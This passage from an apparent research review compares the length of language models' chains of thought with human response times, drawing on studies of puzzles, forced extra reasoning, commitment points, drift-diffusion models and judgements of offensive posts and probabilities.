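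Harder questions still got longer chains. When Hassid and colleagues sorted the maths problems into thirds by how often a model solved them, the hardest third took up to 2.9 times as many tokens as the easiest. A long chain can therefore mean that the question is hard, that the attempt is going badly, or both. The link between length and failure disappeared on the hardest science questions, where DeepSeek-R1 averaged 17,900 tokens for both right and wrong answers.

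### When people give up and models continue

Wang used de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts by people and models. The main analysis covers the ARC grid puzzles and adds 1,637 attempts by six reasoning models to the human attempts.

Among people who tried the same puzzle, successful attempts took about 27 per cent longer than failed ones. Among models, failed attempts were about 31 per cent longer than successful ones. Wang then put both groups into one regression:

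$$\log t = \alpha + \beta c + \beta_M\, c M + \text{puzzle} + \text{solver} + \text{error}$$

Here $t$ is the response time or the number of tokens, $c$ is 1 for a successful attempt, and $M$ is 1 for a model. The puzzle and solver terms adjust for how long each puzzle usually takes and how long each model's chains usually are, with all the people counting as one solver. The interaction $\beta_M$, the slope for models minus the slope for people, was −0.66 log units (95 per cent confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). Since $e^{-0.66}$ is about 0.52, the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people.

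Averaging across all puzzles nearly cancels out the difference in time between people's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People solve easy puzzles quickly and often, which shortens the average successful attempt.

Part of the human pattern comes from people giving up. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made only 16 edits to the grid. Adjusting for the number of edits cut the human slope from 0.24 to 0.13. In contrast, failed model chains contained more hesitant words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful chains of the same length.

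The results for intuitive reasoning pointed in the same direction, with an interaction of −0.41, although the human part of the difference could be due to chance. The results for relational reasoning were less clear. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups, with slopes of 0.42 for people and 0.31 for models. In the joint regression, the slope for models changed to −0.50 and the interaction was −0.97.

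This reversal probably comes from how the joint regression adjusts for difficulty. About 97 per cent of its observations are human, so it estimates how long each question should take almost entirely from human times. If chains lengthen more than human times do on hard questions, some of that extra length will look like an effect of failure. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few different answers could change the result.

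The whole analysis is limited because each model attempted each item only once, so comparing model attempts at the same puzzle means comparing different models. A model may have written more and failed because the puzzle was especially hard for it, which would be an effect of difficulty rather than persistence. The human comparison is also between different people, and careful people may be both slower and more successful. Hassid and colleagues avoided this problem for models by having them attempt each question repeatedly, and also found long failed attempts, but they tested only maths and science questions. There are no matching data here for one person repeating the same puzzle.

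### Making models reason longer

When a model reasons at length and fails, the extra reasoning may not have caused the failure. Wang proposes testing this by giving models randomly chosen token budgets and seeing how accuracy changes.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Does Thinking More always Help?* Whenever a model was about to end its chain of thought, they inserted the word "Wait" and made it continue. The table shows the effect on a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 solving grade-school maths problems.

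| Average reasoning length | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 tokens (no intervention) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 tokens | 87.3% |
| 15,980 tokens | 70.3% |

Extra reasoning helped up to a point and then did harm, and the answers became more varied. Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and calculated their entropy, $-\sum p(y)\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$. Entropy is zero when the answer is always the same. The entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. If the logarithms are natural, 2.79 is the entropy of an even spread over about 16 different answers.

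Ghosal and colleagues attribute even the early gain to this scatter, which gives a model stuck on a wrong answer more chances to land on the right one. They also found that dividing about 16,000 tokens among several separate attempts and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by about 10 points, whereas using them on one long chain lowered it by about 12.

The word "Wait" may cause some of the harm. It often comes before a correction in a chain of thought, so inserting it could push a model to abandon a good answer. The experiment also used only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

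Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, varied the effort setting of OpenAI's o3 on stories that test whether a model can follow what one character believes about another's beliefs. Accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent at the lowest setting to 69.3 per cent at the highest. The setting made little difference on two other tests of social reasoning.

This drop is hard to interpret because Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. A long chain could hit the cap before the model gave an answer. DeepSeek-R1's errors on the same stories cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about 2,048 tokens of English text, so many of these responses may be unfinished.

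### Comparison with the drift-diffusion model

Long failures are compatible with the drift-diffusion model, which predicts slow errors if the drift rate varies between occasions. When a language model starts on a poor approach, the drift rate might be low, making the attempt longer and more likely to fail. This would produce the pattern Hassid and colleagues found. The drift-diffusion model would need something else, such as a rule for giving up, to explain people's quick failures on ARC puzzles, but these puzzles are very different from the quick two-way choices it usually describes.

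Long reasoning on easy problems is harder to reconcile with a diffusion model. A diffusion process stops when it reaches a boundary, but in QwQ's response to 2 + 3, 96 per cent of the tokens came after the first correct answer. A very wide boundary, which would make the first answer only provisional, doesn't explain this well because widening the boundary lengthens close choices by a larger factor than easy ones. Length should then rise more steeply with difficulty, yet Bi and colleagues found that reasoning increased length by the largest factor on easy questions.

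The scatter of answers under forced reasoning fits the model worst. If evidence keeps accumulating, someone forced to continue past the boundary should become more accurate. With the drift rate and the noise both at 1, the accumulated evidence points to the better option 84 per cent of the time after one unit of time, 98 per cent after four and 99.9 per cent after nine. With no drift, choices would stay evenly split between the two options.

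Ghosal and colleagues' models instead became less accurate and gave a wider range of answers. This suggests that later text in a long chain can replace earlier reasoning rather than add to it. A vote over separate attempts is closer to how evidence accumulates in the drift-diffusion model, because each attempt adds partly independent evidence and the combined answer becomes more reliable.

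## Whether the extra reasoning comes before the decision

In the drift-diffusion model, deliberation ends with the decision, so response time minus its fixed parts measures how long the decision took. A chain of thought can continue after a language model has decided, so its length may include tokens that don't measure how long the decision took. The model might settle on an answer in the first sentence and write forty more, or have an answer before it writes anything and then justify it.

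### Finding the commitment point

The commitment point is the place in a chain of thought after which the final answer no longer changes. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, look for it as follows:

1. The model writes a full chain of thought and an answer.
2. The researchers cut the chain after its first sentence, after its second, and so on.
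3. At each cut they insert the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, so the model has to answer from the text so far. They also force an answer with no reasoning at all.
4. They record where the forced answer changes for the last time.

If $A_i$ is the forced answer after sentence $i$, and $A_0$ is the answer without reasoning, the last change comes just after sentence

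$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

and the commitment point is sentence $t^*+1$. If the answer never changes, the commitment point is zero, before the first sentence.

Here is an invented chain of ten sentences, each 40 tokens long, about a question with four options.

| Sentences so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |

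The last change is from D back to C, so the commitment point is sentence 8, with 320 tokens up to it and 80 after. But D appears only once and is probably a slip. Such brief flips occur about three times per chain on exam questions and maths problems. Datta and colleagues filter them out by accepting a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences. If the rule requires three sentences, D never counts and the commitment point moves to sentence 4, with 240 tokens after it.

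However, the rule dates the switch to C slightly late, at sentence 4 instead of sentence 2. It would also never count a change in the last two sentences, which could make a model look more settled than it was.

### How much text comes after it

Datta and colleagues tested four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on four tasks. The table gives results for the smallest Qwen3 model and for gpt-oss-20b at high effort, with brief flips included.

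| Task | Qwen3-4B: answer never changed | Qwen3-4B: text after commitment | gpt-oss-20b: answer never changed | gpt-oss-20b: text after commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 59% | 36% | 56% | 47% |
| Maths problems | 19% | 43% | 10% | 40% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Choosing a software tool | 98% | 41% | 87% | 53% |

The percentages of text seem to exclude chains in which the answer never changed, because all the text in those chains comes after the commitment point. Including them would raise Qwen3-4B's average on exam questions from 36 to about 73 per cent.

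"Decide early" is a good description of the chains without a change. In the others, the last change usually came around the middle or later. On harder tests, including graduate-level science questions and problems from the 2026 AIME competition, 32 to 67 per cent of the text came after the last change.

Much of the text added by a higher effort setting may also come after the model has committed to an answer. On maths problems where gpt-oss-20b changed its answer, the reported figures imply that its chains grew from about 1,200 tokens at medium effort to 2,100 at high effort. About 60 per cent of the extra text came after the commitment point.

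Most of this text has little effect on accuracy. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from Qwen3-4B's internal activations whether the model's current answer would be its final one. Stopping the model when the classifier's confidence was high saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 per cent.

### A leading answer is not yet a decision

A forced answer shows which option is ahead, but the decision may still be in progress. In the drift-diffusion model, the running total of evidence can favour one option for a long time before it reaches the boundary, and all of that time is deliberation, even if the same option stays ahead throughout.

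The average time between the last change of lead and the decision is

$$\frac{a}{v}\coth\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right) - \frac{s^2}{v^2}$$

where coth is 1 divided by tanh. With the boundary $a$, the drift rate $v$ and the noise $s$ all at 1, this is 0.31 time units out of an average decision time of 0.76, or 41 per cent. The share falls to a third as the drift rate approaches zero and rises to 56 per cent at a drift rate of 2.

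A process that stopped the moment it decided would therefore appear to spend a third to a half of its time "after commitment". The table's figures for exam questions and maths problems are in this range, so on their own they don't show that models explain decisions they have already made. The chains whose answer never changed and the small loss of accuracy from stopping early are better evidence, but both could also result from a boundary that is wider than necessary.

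### How confidence and accuracy grow

Measuring the probability a model assigns to each option can distinguish a slight lead from a firm decision. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut chains at every tenth of their length and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They tested five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on 198 graduate-level science questions and about 12,000 exam questions.

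The probability of the final answer generally rose throughout the chain. Accuracy on the science questions was 31 to 42 per cent without reasoning and 49 to 73 per cent with the full chain. The steepest gains came in the last 40 per cent of the text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally decide early and use the rest of the chain only to explain the decision.

Ballon and colleagues also checked whether any text of the same length would help. They replaced the chain of thought with other text, forced an answer, and compared the accuracy with that of answers given without reasoning.

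| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own chain | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A chain about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own chain, with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

The content of the chain affects the answer. Some of the late gain may come from sentences that state a conclusion, but a model that had already reached that conclusion should have given it when forced to answer earlier.

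By the end, models were almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. A constant boundary would produce this, since the evidence reaches the same level whichever option the model chooses, but ordinary overconfidence would too.

Forcing an answer can also distort it. Qwen3-8B often wrote a formatting command to box its answer, which made it more likely to choose A when forced to reply with a single letter. As a result, its accuracy seemed to collapse in the last tenth of the chain. A late change of answer can therefore be a side effect of the measurement.

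Text that a model has already written also makes its answer harder to change. Ballon and colleagues took one model's unfinished chains, in cases where its forced answer was wrong, and had another, usually stronger, model continue them. On the science questions, the second model reached the right answer 43 to 68 per cent of the time when it continued from the first fifth of the chain, but only 26 to 50 per cent of the time when it continued from the first four-fifths. Part of this drop is probably because the questions that the first model still gets wrong late in its chain tend to be harder.

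### Hu's objection and the reply

Yueqing Hu objected to de Varda and colleagues that chains of thought may be "performative scaffolding". As Hu and Wang explain it, each token influences the tokens after it, but the text doesn't faithfully describe the computation that produces the answer. For example, a model might write that it is carrying a one but get the sum another way.

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used the internal activations of two large models, one of them a version of DeepSeek-R1, to estimate which answer the model favoured at each point in its reasoning. The model often appeared to favour an answer already while its text still read like deliberation, especially early in the reasoning on easier tasks. But turning points such as "wait" seemed to occur in responses where the model really was uncertain.

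Hu and Wang accept de Varda and colleagues' reply that a chain's length can track human effort even if the chain isn't a transparent record of the model's reasoning. They compare chains to what people say when they think aloud, which isn't a transparent record either. Someone may misdescribe how they do a sum and still talk for longer when the sum is harder.

This is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but it abandons the claim that the chain records deliberation. A model may write out arguments for both sides of a choice without having been undecided. The reply also doesn't establish that the text comes before the decision. Harder problems take longer to explain as well as to solve, so a longer chain could be an explanation written after the decision.

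Hu and Wang argue that the length of a purely performative chain should depend only on coarse cues, such as the length of the question, whereas the chains in their experiment were usually longer for sums that involved carrying. But an explanation written after the model had settled on an answer would probably include the carrying too. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to know whether harder sums lengthen the part of the chain that comes before the model commits to an answer.

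### Counting letters

In some tasks the reasoning clearly comes first. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. If the targets are A and B, a running count is enough:

$$z_i = z_{i-1} + x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is +1 for an A, −1 for a B and 0 for any other letter. This is like the running total in the drift-diffusion model, but without the noise. Each model had to wait for the last letter, and then answered either directly or after writing a chain of thought.

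Direct answers were little better than guesses. To find out why, Xue and colleagues estimated how much each letter in the sequence affected the final answer, and found that the last few had far too much influence. After reasoning, the models did better and gave all the letters nearly equal weight. In most of the chains the researchers inspected, the model went back through the letters, wrote out counts, and based its final answer partly on them.

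Here the models build up a written count, and the reasoning seems to produce the decision rather than justify it. However, Xue and colleagues selected the chains they describe in detail, and they can't rule out that the models had already formed a count and the reasoning only made it easier to use.

The experiment doesn't show a threshold, because the models had to wait for every letter. Chain length depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the counts were. With 40 letters, all of them targets, the closest split was about 21 to 19 and the most lopsided about 24 to 16. Chains were somewhat shorter for lopsided splits, but a model that counts all 40 letters does about the same work either way. In the drift-diffusion model, by contrast, lopsided evidence ends deliberation sooner.

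In a second experiment, the models could answer before the last letter but wrote no chain of thought. Xue and colleagues ran it to test whether feedback over ten games would improve direct answers, but the feedback made the models more confident and less accurate. The researchers didn't fit a drift-diffusion model to either experiment or run a matching experiment with people.

### Finding the biased button

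Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In each game, one of four buttons turns red 90 per cent of the time and the other three 50 per cent. The player tests one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Forty-six people each played 100 games, and the models played a text version.

A red result multiplies the odds that the tested button is the biased one by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), and a green result multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1 divided by 0.5). Three reds from button A, with no other tests, raise the probability that A is biased from 25 to 66 per cent.

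People named the right button in about 61 per cent of games, compared with 67.8 per cent for the best possible strategy. Guiomar and colleagues divided each player's shortfall into losses from testing the wrong buttons and losses from misusing the results. Across eight models, more reasoning reduced the losses from misusing the results by 10.9 percentage points and those from testing the wrong buttons by only 3.0.

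They fitted a model with a memory and a choice rule to describe how players used the results. The memory adds up the evidence from each round, and one setting determines whether old or recent rounds count for less. Another setting, $\kappa$, determines how closely the final choice follows the evidence. With perfect memory and no bias towards particular buttons, the chance of naming a button is proportional to its probability raised to the power $\kappa$. In the example above, a player names A 66 per cent of the time with $\kappa = 1$ and 92 per cent with $\kappa = 2$. More reasoning usually brought language models closer to perfect memory and raised $\kappa$.

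In this game, evidence accumulates over rounds, but the analogy with response time requires it to accumulate over the tokens of a single chain of thought. The game also fixes the number of rounds, so it can't show whether evidence accumulates to a threshold. The fitted model predicts choices but not how long they take, so it isn't a drift-diffusion model.

One game played by gpt-oss-20b suggests that evidence accumulates in the model's activations. The evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring A around round 11. At high effort, the activations moved away from their usual pattern for C in round 12 and settled on the pattern for A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed close to the pattern for C. This is a single example, and it doesn't show that the activations caused the choice.

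A better test for a threshold would let a reasoning model stop gathering evidence at any point. Researchers could then vary how informative each observation was and check whether the model always stopped at the same level of confidence.

### Which tokens to count

The number of tokens a model writes before it commits to an answer is a closer counterpart of human decision time than total length, which also includes any later explanation and checking. A correlation of 0.60 between human response time and the number of tokens before commitment would fall to 0.42 for total length if the amounts of text before and after commitment varied equally across questions, and the amount after was unrelated to the amount before or to human response time.

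De Varda and colleagues counted the whole chain, including any text after the decision, so their correlations may understate the match between human and model decision times. They could also overstate the match if much of the correlation comes from harder problems taking longer to explain.

Counting up to the last change of answer leaves out the time between an answer taking the lead and reaching the decision boundary. Researchers could partly correct for this by counting until the probability of the final answer stays above, say, 90 per cent. The count is also zero whenever the answer never changes, as on 59 per cent of Qwen3-4B's exam questions. These zeros have no logarithm and don't show which of the questions were harder. The probability of the answer before any reasoning might show this, since a model that starts at 40 per cent is less sure than one that starts at 95 per cent.

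The commitment point depends only on the model's own final answer, so researchers can also measure it on questions that have no correct answer.

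## Close judgements that have no correct answer

A hard sum takes more steps than an easy one, so its chain of thought may be longer for that reason alone. Judging which of two posts is more offensive is a better test of hesitation, because the choice gets harder as the posts become closer in offensiveness, even if their length and the kind of comparison stay the same.

### Which post is worse?

Davidson gave this task to 1,854 adults in the United States and to six reasoning models. Each person saw 15 pairs of invented posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate-speech policy copied from the social network X. Davidson made 210,000 posts by combining seven kinds of language with other features, such as swearing, topic, the author's apparent race and gender, replies and number of likes.

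The seven kinds of language run from no slur, through generic insults, to homophobic and racist slurs. People in an earlier experiment had rated how offensive each kind was, which put the seven in order. Davidson therefore knew how close a pair was before anyone judged it. He also drew the pairs at random, so close and distant pairs did not differ systematically in topic, likes or anything else.

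This design avoids two problems with the studies of sums and puzzles. The posts are about 15 words long whichever slur they contain, so close pairs don't take longer to read or restate. And since the posts are invented and the judgements have no right answer, a model can't be reproducing the length of a worked solution it saw in training. Davidson accepts that it may have learned a general habit of writing more about ambiguous comparisons, but length would still depend on closeness if it had.

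The models saw the same pairs as images and had to answer with a single letter. Davidson measured how long people took to make their first click, and the median was 11.4 seconds. People got faster with practice, from an average of 31.7 seconds on the first pair to 13.2 on the last, so he adjusted for the order of the pairs and for each person's usual speed.

When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31 per cent longer than on other pairs. The models' chains of thought grew more, by 51 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 107 per cent for o3, 142 per cent for Google's Gemma 4, 194 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL, 222 per cent for Grok 4 and 306 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B.

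Reading time could explain much of the gap between people and models. Two posts of 15 words each take perhaps 7.5 seconds to read. If a typical response takes 10.5 seconds, a 31 per cent rise brings it to about 13.8, and the time not spent reading more than doubles, from 3 seconds to 6.3. That would be about the same proportional increase as o3's. But people who spot a racist slur may click without reading the rest, so some of the 31 per cent may come from skipped reading on the easy pairs.

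The effect also appears when the slurs differ. People were fastest when a racist post appeared next to one with no slur. When a homophobic post appeared next to a racist one, they took 26 per cent longer and Grok 4 used more than ten times as many tokens.

People were slowest when neither post was very offensive, taking 69 per cent longer over two posts without slurs than over the combination they judged fastest. People are also slower to choose between two snacks they like less. Not all the models shared this pattern. Grok 4, for example, wrote most about pairs of anti-White posts and about racist posts next to homophobic ones.

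### Why averages correlate so much better than single decisions

For individual pairs, the correlation between human response time and chain length was only 0.15 to 0.19, depending on the model. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the times and token counts over all pairs with the same combination of slurs.

An invented example shows how both can be true. It gives a person's time and a model's token count for every decision, with four decisions about each of three kinds of pair.

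| Slurs | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 3 s, 50 tokens | 17 s, 50 tokens | 3 s, 350 tokens | 17 s, 350 tokens | 10 s, 200 tokens |
| Similar | 5 s, 250 tokens | 19 s, 250 tokens | 5 s, 550 tokens | 19 s, 550 tokens | 12 s, 400 tokens |
| Identical | 7 s, 450 tokens | 21 s, 450 tokens | 7 s, 750 tokens | 21 s, 750 tokens | 14 s, 600 tokens |

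Closeness adds only a few seconds to each human time, while a slow person takes 14 seconds longer than a quick one. Over the 12 decisions, the correlation between seconds and tokens is 0.17. Averaging cancels out the differences between people and leaves only the effect of closeness, and the correlation across the three averages is 1.

Averaging helps here only because each group contains pairs of the same kind. If we sorted the 12 decisions into groups at random, averaging would shrink the effect of closeness along with the noise, and the correlation would typically be no higher than before. When Davidson checked this with his own data, random groups of the same sizes gave average correlations of 0.14 to 0.19, the same as single pairs.

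He also grouped the pairs more finely. The last column estimates the highest correlation any predictor could reach, given the noise in the human averages.

| Pairs grouped by | Groups | Pairs per group | Correlation | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs, topics and authors' identities | 4,284 | about 6 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 64 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs only | 28 | 967 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

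The correlations are near the maximum in every row, so they are limited mostly by noise in the human times. They could still depend on the seven combinations in which the slurs were identical, since seeing the same word twice might affect people and models for reasons unrelated to closeness. Across the other 21 combinations, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.88.

These averages support the claim that similar causes lengthen human deliberation and model reasoning, but they don't show that a single long chain indicates a close pair. A model's chain length on a single pair may be a better indicator of closeness than a person's deliberation time. Whether the slurs matched explains about 20 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of chain length for Gemini and 17 per cent for Grok 4, while all the features together explain 6.6 per cent of the variance in single human times.

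About one pair in seven had matching slurs. If the logarithm of Gemini's chain length followed one bell curve for matching pairs and another for the rest, roughly 45 per cent of the longest fifth of its chains would be about matching pairs. A moderator could use chain length to decide which cases to review first, although more than half of the pairs picked out this way would have different slurs.

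Models also agreed with people less often when they wrote longer chains. In the fifth of pairs where a model wrote the most, it chose the same post as the person 51 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with 75 to 95 per cent in the fifth where it wrote the least. Only one person judged each pair, so these figures don't show whether two people would have agreed with each other more often than the model and the person did.

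### Weak evidence or more things to check

In a drift-diffusion model, decisions between close pairs are slow because the evidence is weak. The drift rate here would depend on how much worse one post is than the other.

Davidson proposes a different explanation, which draws on research into simple decision rules by Gerd Gigerenzer, Daniel Goldstein and others. A person or model following such a rule would proceed like this:

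1. Compare the posts on the most important attribute, which here is the slur.
2. If one post is clearly worse on that attribute, choose it and stop.
3. Otherwise, move to the next attribute, such as swearing or the topic, and repeat.

In this attribute search, close pairs take longer because they require more comparisons, even if no single comparison is difficult. Suppose a model checks the slur, then swearing, then the topic, and decides at the first difference. When the slurs differ, it makes one comparison. When they match, a difference in swearing decides half of the cases and a difference in topic decides four-fifths of the rest, so the model makes about 2.6 comparisons on average. If every comparison took the same number of tokens, chains would be about 160 per cent longer when the slurs match, in the middle of the range Davidson found.

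The size of the effect doesn't rule out accumulation, however. With a constant boundary, a tie takes

$$\frac{av/s^2}{\tanh(av/s^2)}$$

times as long as a choice with drift rate $v$. A tenfold difference like Grok 4's requires $av/s^2$ to be about 10, which means that the easy choice almost always goes the same way. That is plausible for a racist post next to one without a slur.

Davidson and two assistants read 200 of Gemini's summaries of its chains of thought to see what the reasoning was about. Half of the summaries were about pairs of posts with the same slur. A summary counted as mentioning a feature if at least two of the three readers thought it did. The posts' topic came up in 95 per cent of summaries when the slurs matched and 78 per cent when they differed. Replies and likes also came up more often when the slurs matched. In one case, both posts contained racial slurs, and Gemini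 chose the one with 26 likes and an approving reply over the one with 2 likes, because "engagement is critical here".

This favours attribute search, since accumulation alone doesn't predict that the reasoning will turn to different features when the posts are close. But longer chains have more room to mention every feature. Two results also contradict the strict version of the search. It predicts that the reasoning will stop at the slur whenever the slurs differ, but most summaries in those cases mentioned the topic too. And it predicts that chains will be equally long for any two different slurs, but they were longer when the two were similarly offensive.

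A looser version, in which the slur decides the judgement only if the difference is large, fits both the summaries and the chain-of-thought lengths. It is hard to distinguish from a drift-diffusion model that draws evidence from several attributes in turn. The models' lengths also tended to form two clusters, as expected if some searches stopped at the slur and others continued. But Davidson points out that a single process could produce the same clusters from a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

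Pairs in which post A looks worse on some attributes and better on others would separate the explanations better. In the invented example below, a positive number means post A looks worse on that attribute. The last column gives the mean decision time in the drift-diffusion model when the drift rate is half the total and the boundary and noise are both 1.

| Pair | Slur | Swearing | Replies | Likes | Total | Attributes searched | Accumulation time |
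|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worse on everything | +4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| A worse on the slur only | +4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Same slur, A worse on the rest | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |

Under attribute search, the second pair should be as quick as the first, and the third should be the slowest. Under accumulation, the second pair should be the slowest, because the other attributes nearly cancel out the slur. Davidson's posts already include many such pairs, since he varied every attribute independently.

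Another test would be to cut the open-weight models' chains after each sentence and force an answer, as Datta and colleagues did with exam questions. If a model is searching, the probability of its answer should stay near 50 per cent until the model reaches an attribute that distinguishes the posts, then jump. If it is accumulating evidence, the probability should change gradually.

### Judging how likely something is

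*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) studied another kind of judgement without a correct answer. The researchers split each of 105 questions from COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, into two, giving 210 items called ProbCOPA. Each item has a situation, such as a drought, and a possible effect, such as the crops perishing. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each effect was from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models rated every item 30 times.

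To measure how much people disagreed about an item, Kamath and colleagues used differential entropy,

$$h = -\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$$

where $f(x)$ is the density of ratings at $x$. It is higher when the ratings are more spread out. Ratings spread evenly over 20 points of the scale have an entropy of about 3.0, and ratings spread evenly over 80 points have an entropy of about 4.4.

The table shows the rank correlations of each model's average reasoning length with human disagreement and with human response time. Grok 4.1 Fast is missing because it doesn't report its reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kamath and colleagues counted all output tokens, which include a very short answer.

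| Model | Length and human disagreement | Length and human response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Every model wrote more about the items that people disagreed on, but length correlated only weakly with human response time. People's disagreement and their response times had a rank correlation of just 0.31. If Gemini's length were related to response time only through disagreement, we would expect a correlation of about 0.50 × 0.31, or 0.16, which is close to the 0.18 Kamath and colleagues found. For Kimi K2 and Qwen3, the same calculation gives about 0.10 and 0.08, well below the observed correlations, so something else must also link their lengths to human response times.

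The weak link to response time doesn't contradict Davidson's result. He chose pairs that ranged from identical slurs to opposite ends of the order, and his highest correlations came from averages over hundreds of pairs. People in the ProbCOPA experiment moved a slider instead of choosing between two options, so their response times include the time spent finding a position on the scale. Kamath and colleagues also limited each response to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some of the longest chains short.

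The longer chains didn't lead the models to more uncertain answers. People disagreed most about effects of medium likelihood, but the models seldom gave ratings near the middle, and their ratings almost never varied as much between attempts as people's ratings varied from one another. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the chains and found that 90 contained alternative outcomes. In one, about a flat bicycle tyre, Kimi K2 wrote that the owner might pump it up, replace it, take it to a shop or do nothing. A situation that allows more outcomes gives a model more to write about and people more to disagree about, which could produce the correlation even if the model doesn't hesitate.

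Some models may not reason about such questions at all, in which case response length can't show how close a judgement is. In a follow-up on 30 of the items, Claude Opus 4.6 always produced ten output tokens at low and medium effort and gave nearly the same rating on every attempt.

### Disagreement and closeness

A question can divide a group even if nobody finds it difficult, as may have happened with the films in Wang and Zaman's experiment. If 100 people each choose once between two options and split evenly, they might all be undecided, or they might form two camps with strong and opposite preferences.

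If person $i$ chooses the first option with probability $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over the group, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i$$

The left-hand side depends only on how the group splits. The first term on the right measures how inconsistent each person is, which is a sign that the judgement is close for that person. The second measures how much people differ from one another. The table applies this to the two groups and gives mean decision times from the drift-diffusion model for drift rates of 0 and ±2.

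| Group | Each person's $p_i$ | Group's split | Inconsistency | Differences between people | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone undecided | 0.50 | 50 to 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two opposed camps | 0.98 or 0.02 | 50 to 50 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

The split is the same, but the undecided group takes about twice as long to answer. If each person answers only once, a researcher can't tell which term the split comes from. Asking the same people the question repeatedly would separate the two terms.

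The ratings in ProbCOPA don't seem to come from groups with opposing views. For every item, a statistical test was consistent with a single peak in the ratings, although with fewer than 30 people per item it could easily have missed a second one. A single peak doesn't mean that each person was unsure, since one person might firmly believe that an effect is 60 per cent likely and another that it is 80 per cent likely.

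The length of a model's chain of thought may depend more on how much people disagree than on the model's own uncertainty, because the model learned from text by many people. A topic on which people have argued for opposite views gives it more arguments to reproduce, even if it always reaches the same answer. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make models much better at recognising such disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) describes an experiment that used the word "Wait" to extend models' reasoning, as Ghosal and colleagues did. The extra reasoning rarely produced a statistically significant improvement in predicting how human raters would disagree.

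A better measure of how close a judgement is for a particular model is how often that model changes its answer when asked again. Kamath and colleagues collected 30 attempts per item, so their data could be used to measure this, although the models' ratings varied so little that there may not be much variation to explain.

### Contested moral cases

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 everyday conflicts that people had described online. When asked about each conflict three times, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time in 96.1 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four, did so in 86.6 per cent. But pairs of models agreed with each other in only 70.8 per cent of cases on average. The models therefore disagreed on many cases that were not close for any of them.

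Some cases seemed close for a particular model, because its verdicts varied between attempts. Small changes to the story were most likely to reverse the verdict in these cases. In one story, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody, but blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong.

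People can also agree that a choice is evenly balanced. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes characters facing serious dilemmas in medicine, business and other fields. Some characters care equally about the values on both sides, so the correct answer to whether they would accept an action is "ambiguous". Three people who didn't know the intended answers agreed almost perfectly about the whole set of descriptions. GPT-5 recognised only 24 per cent of the balanced cases, compared with 95 per cent of the cases in which the character was drawn to both values but put one first.

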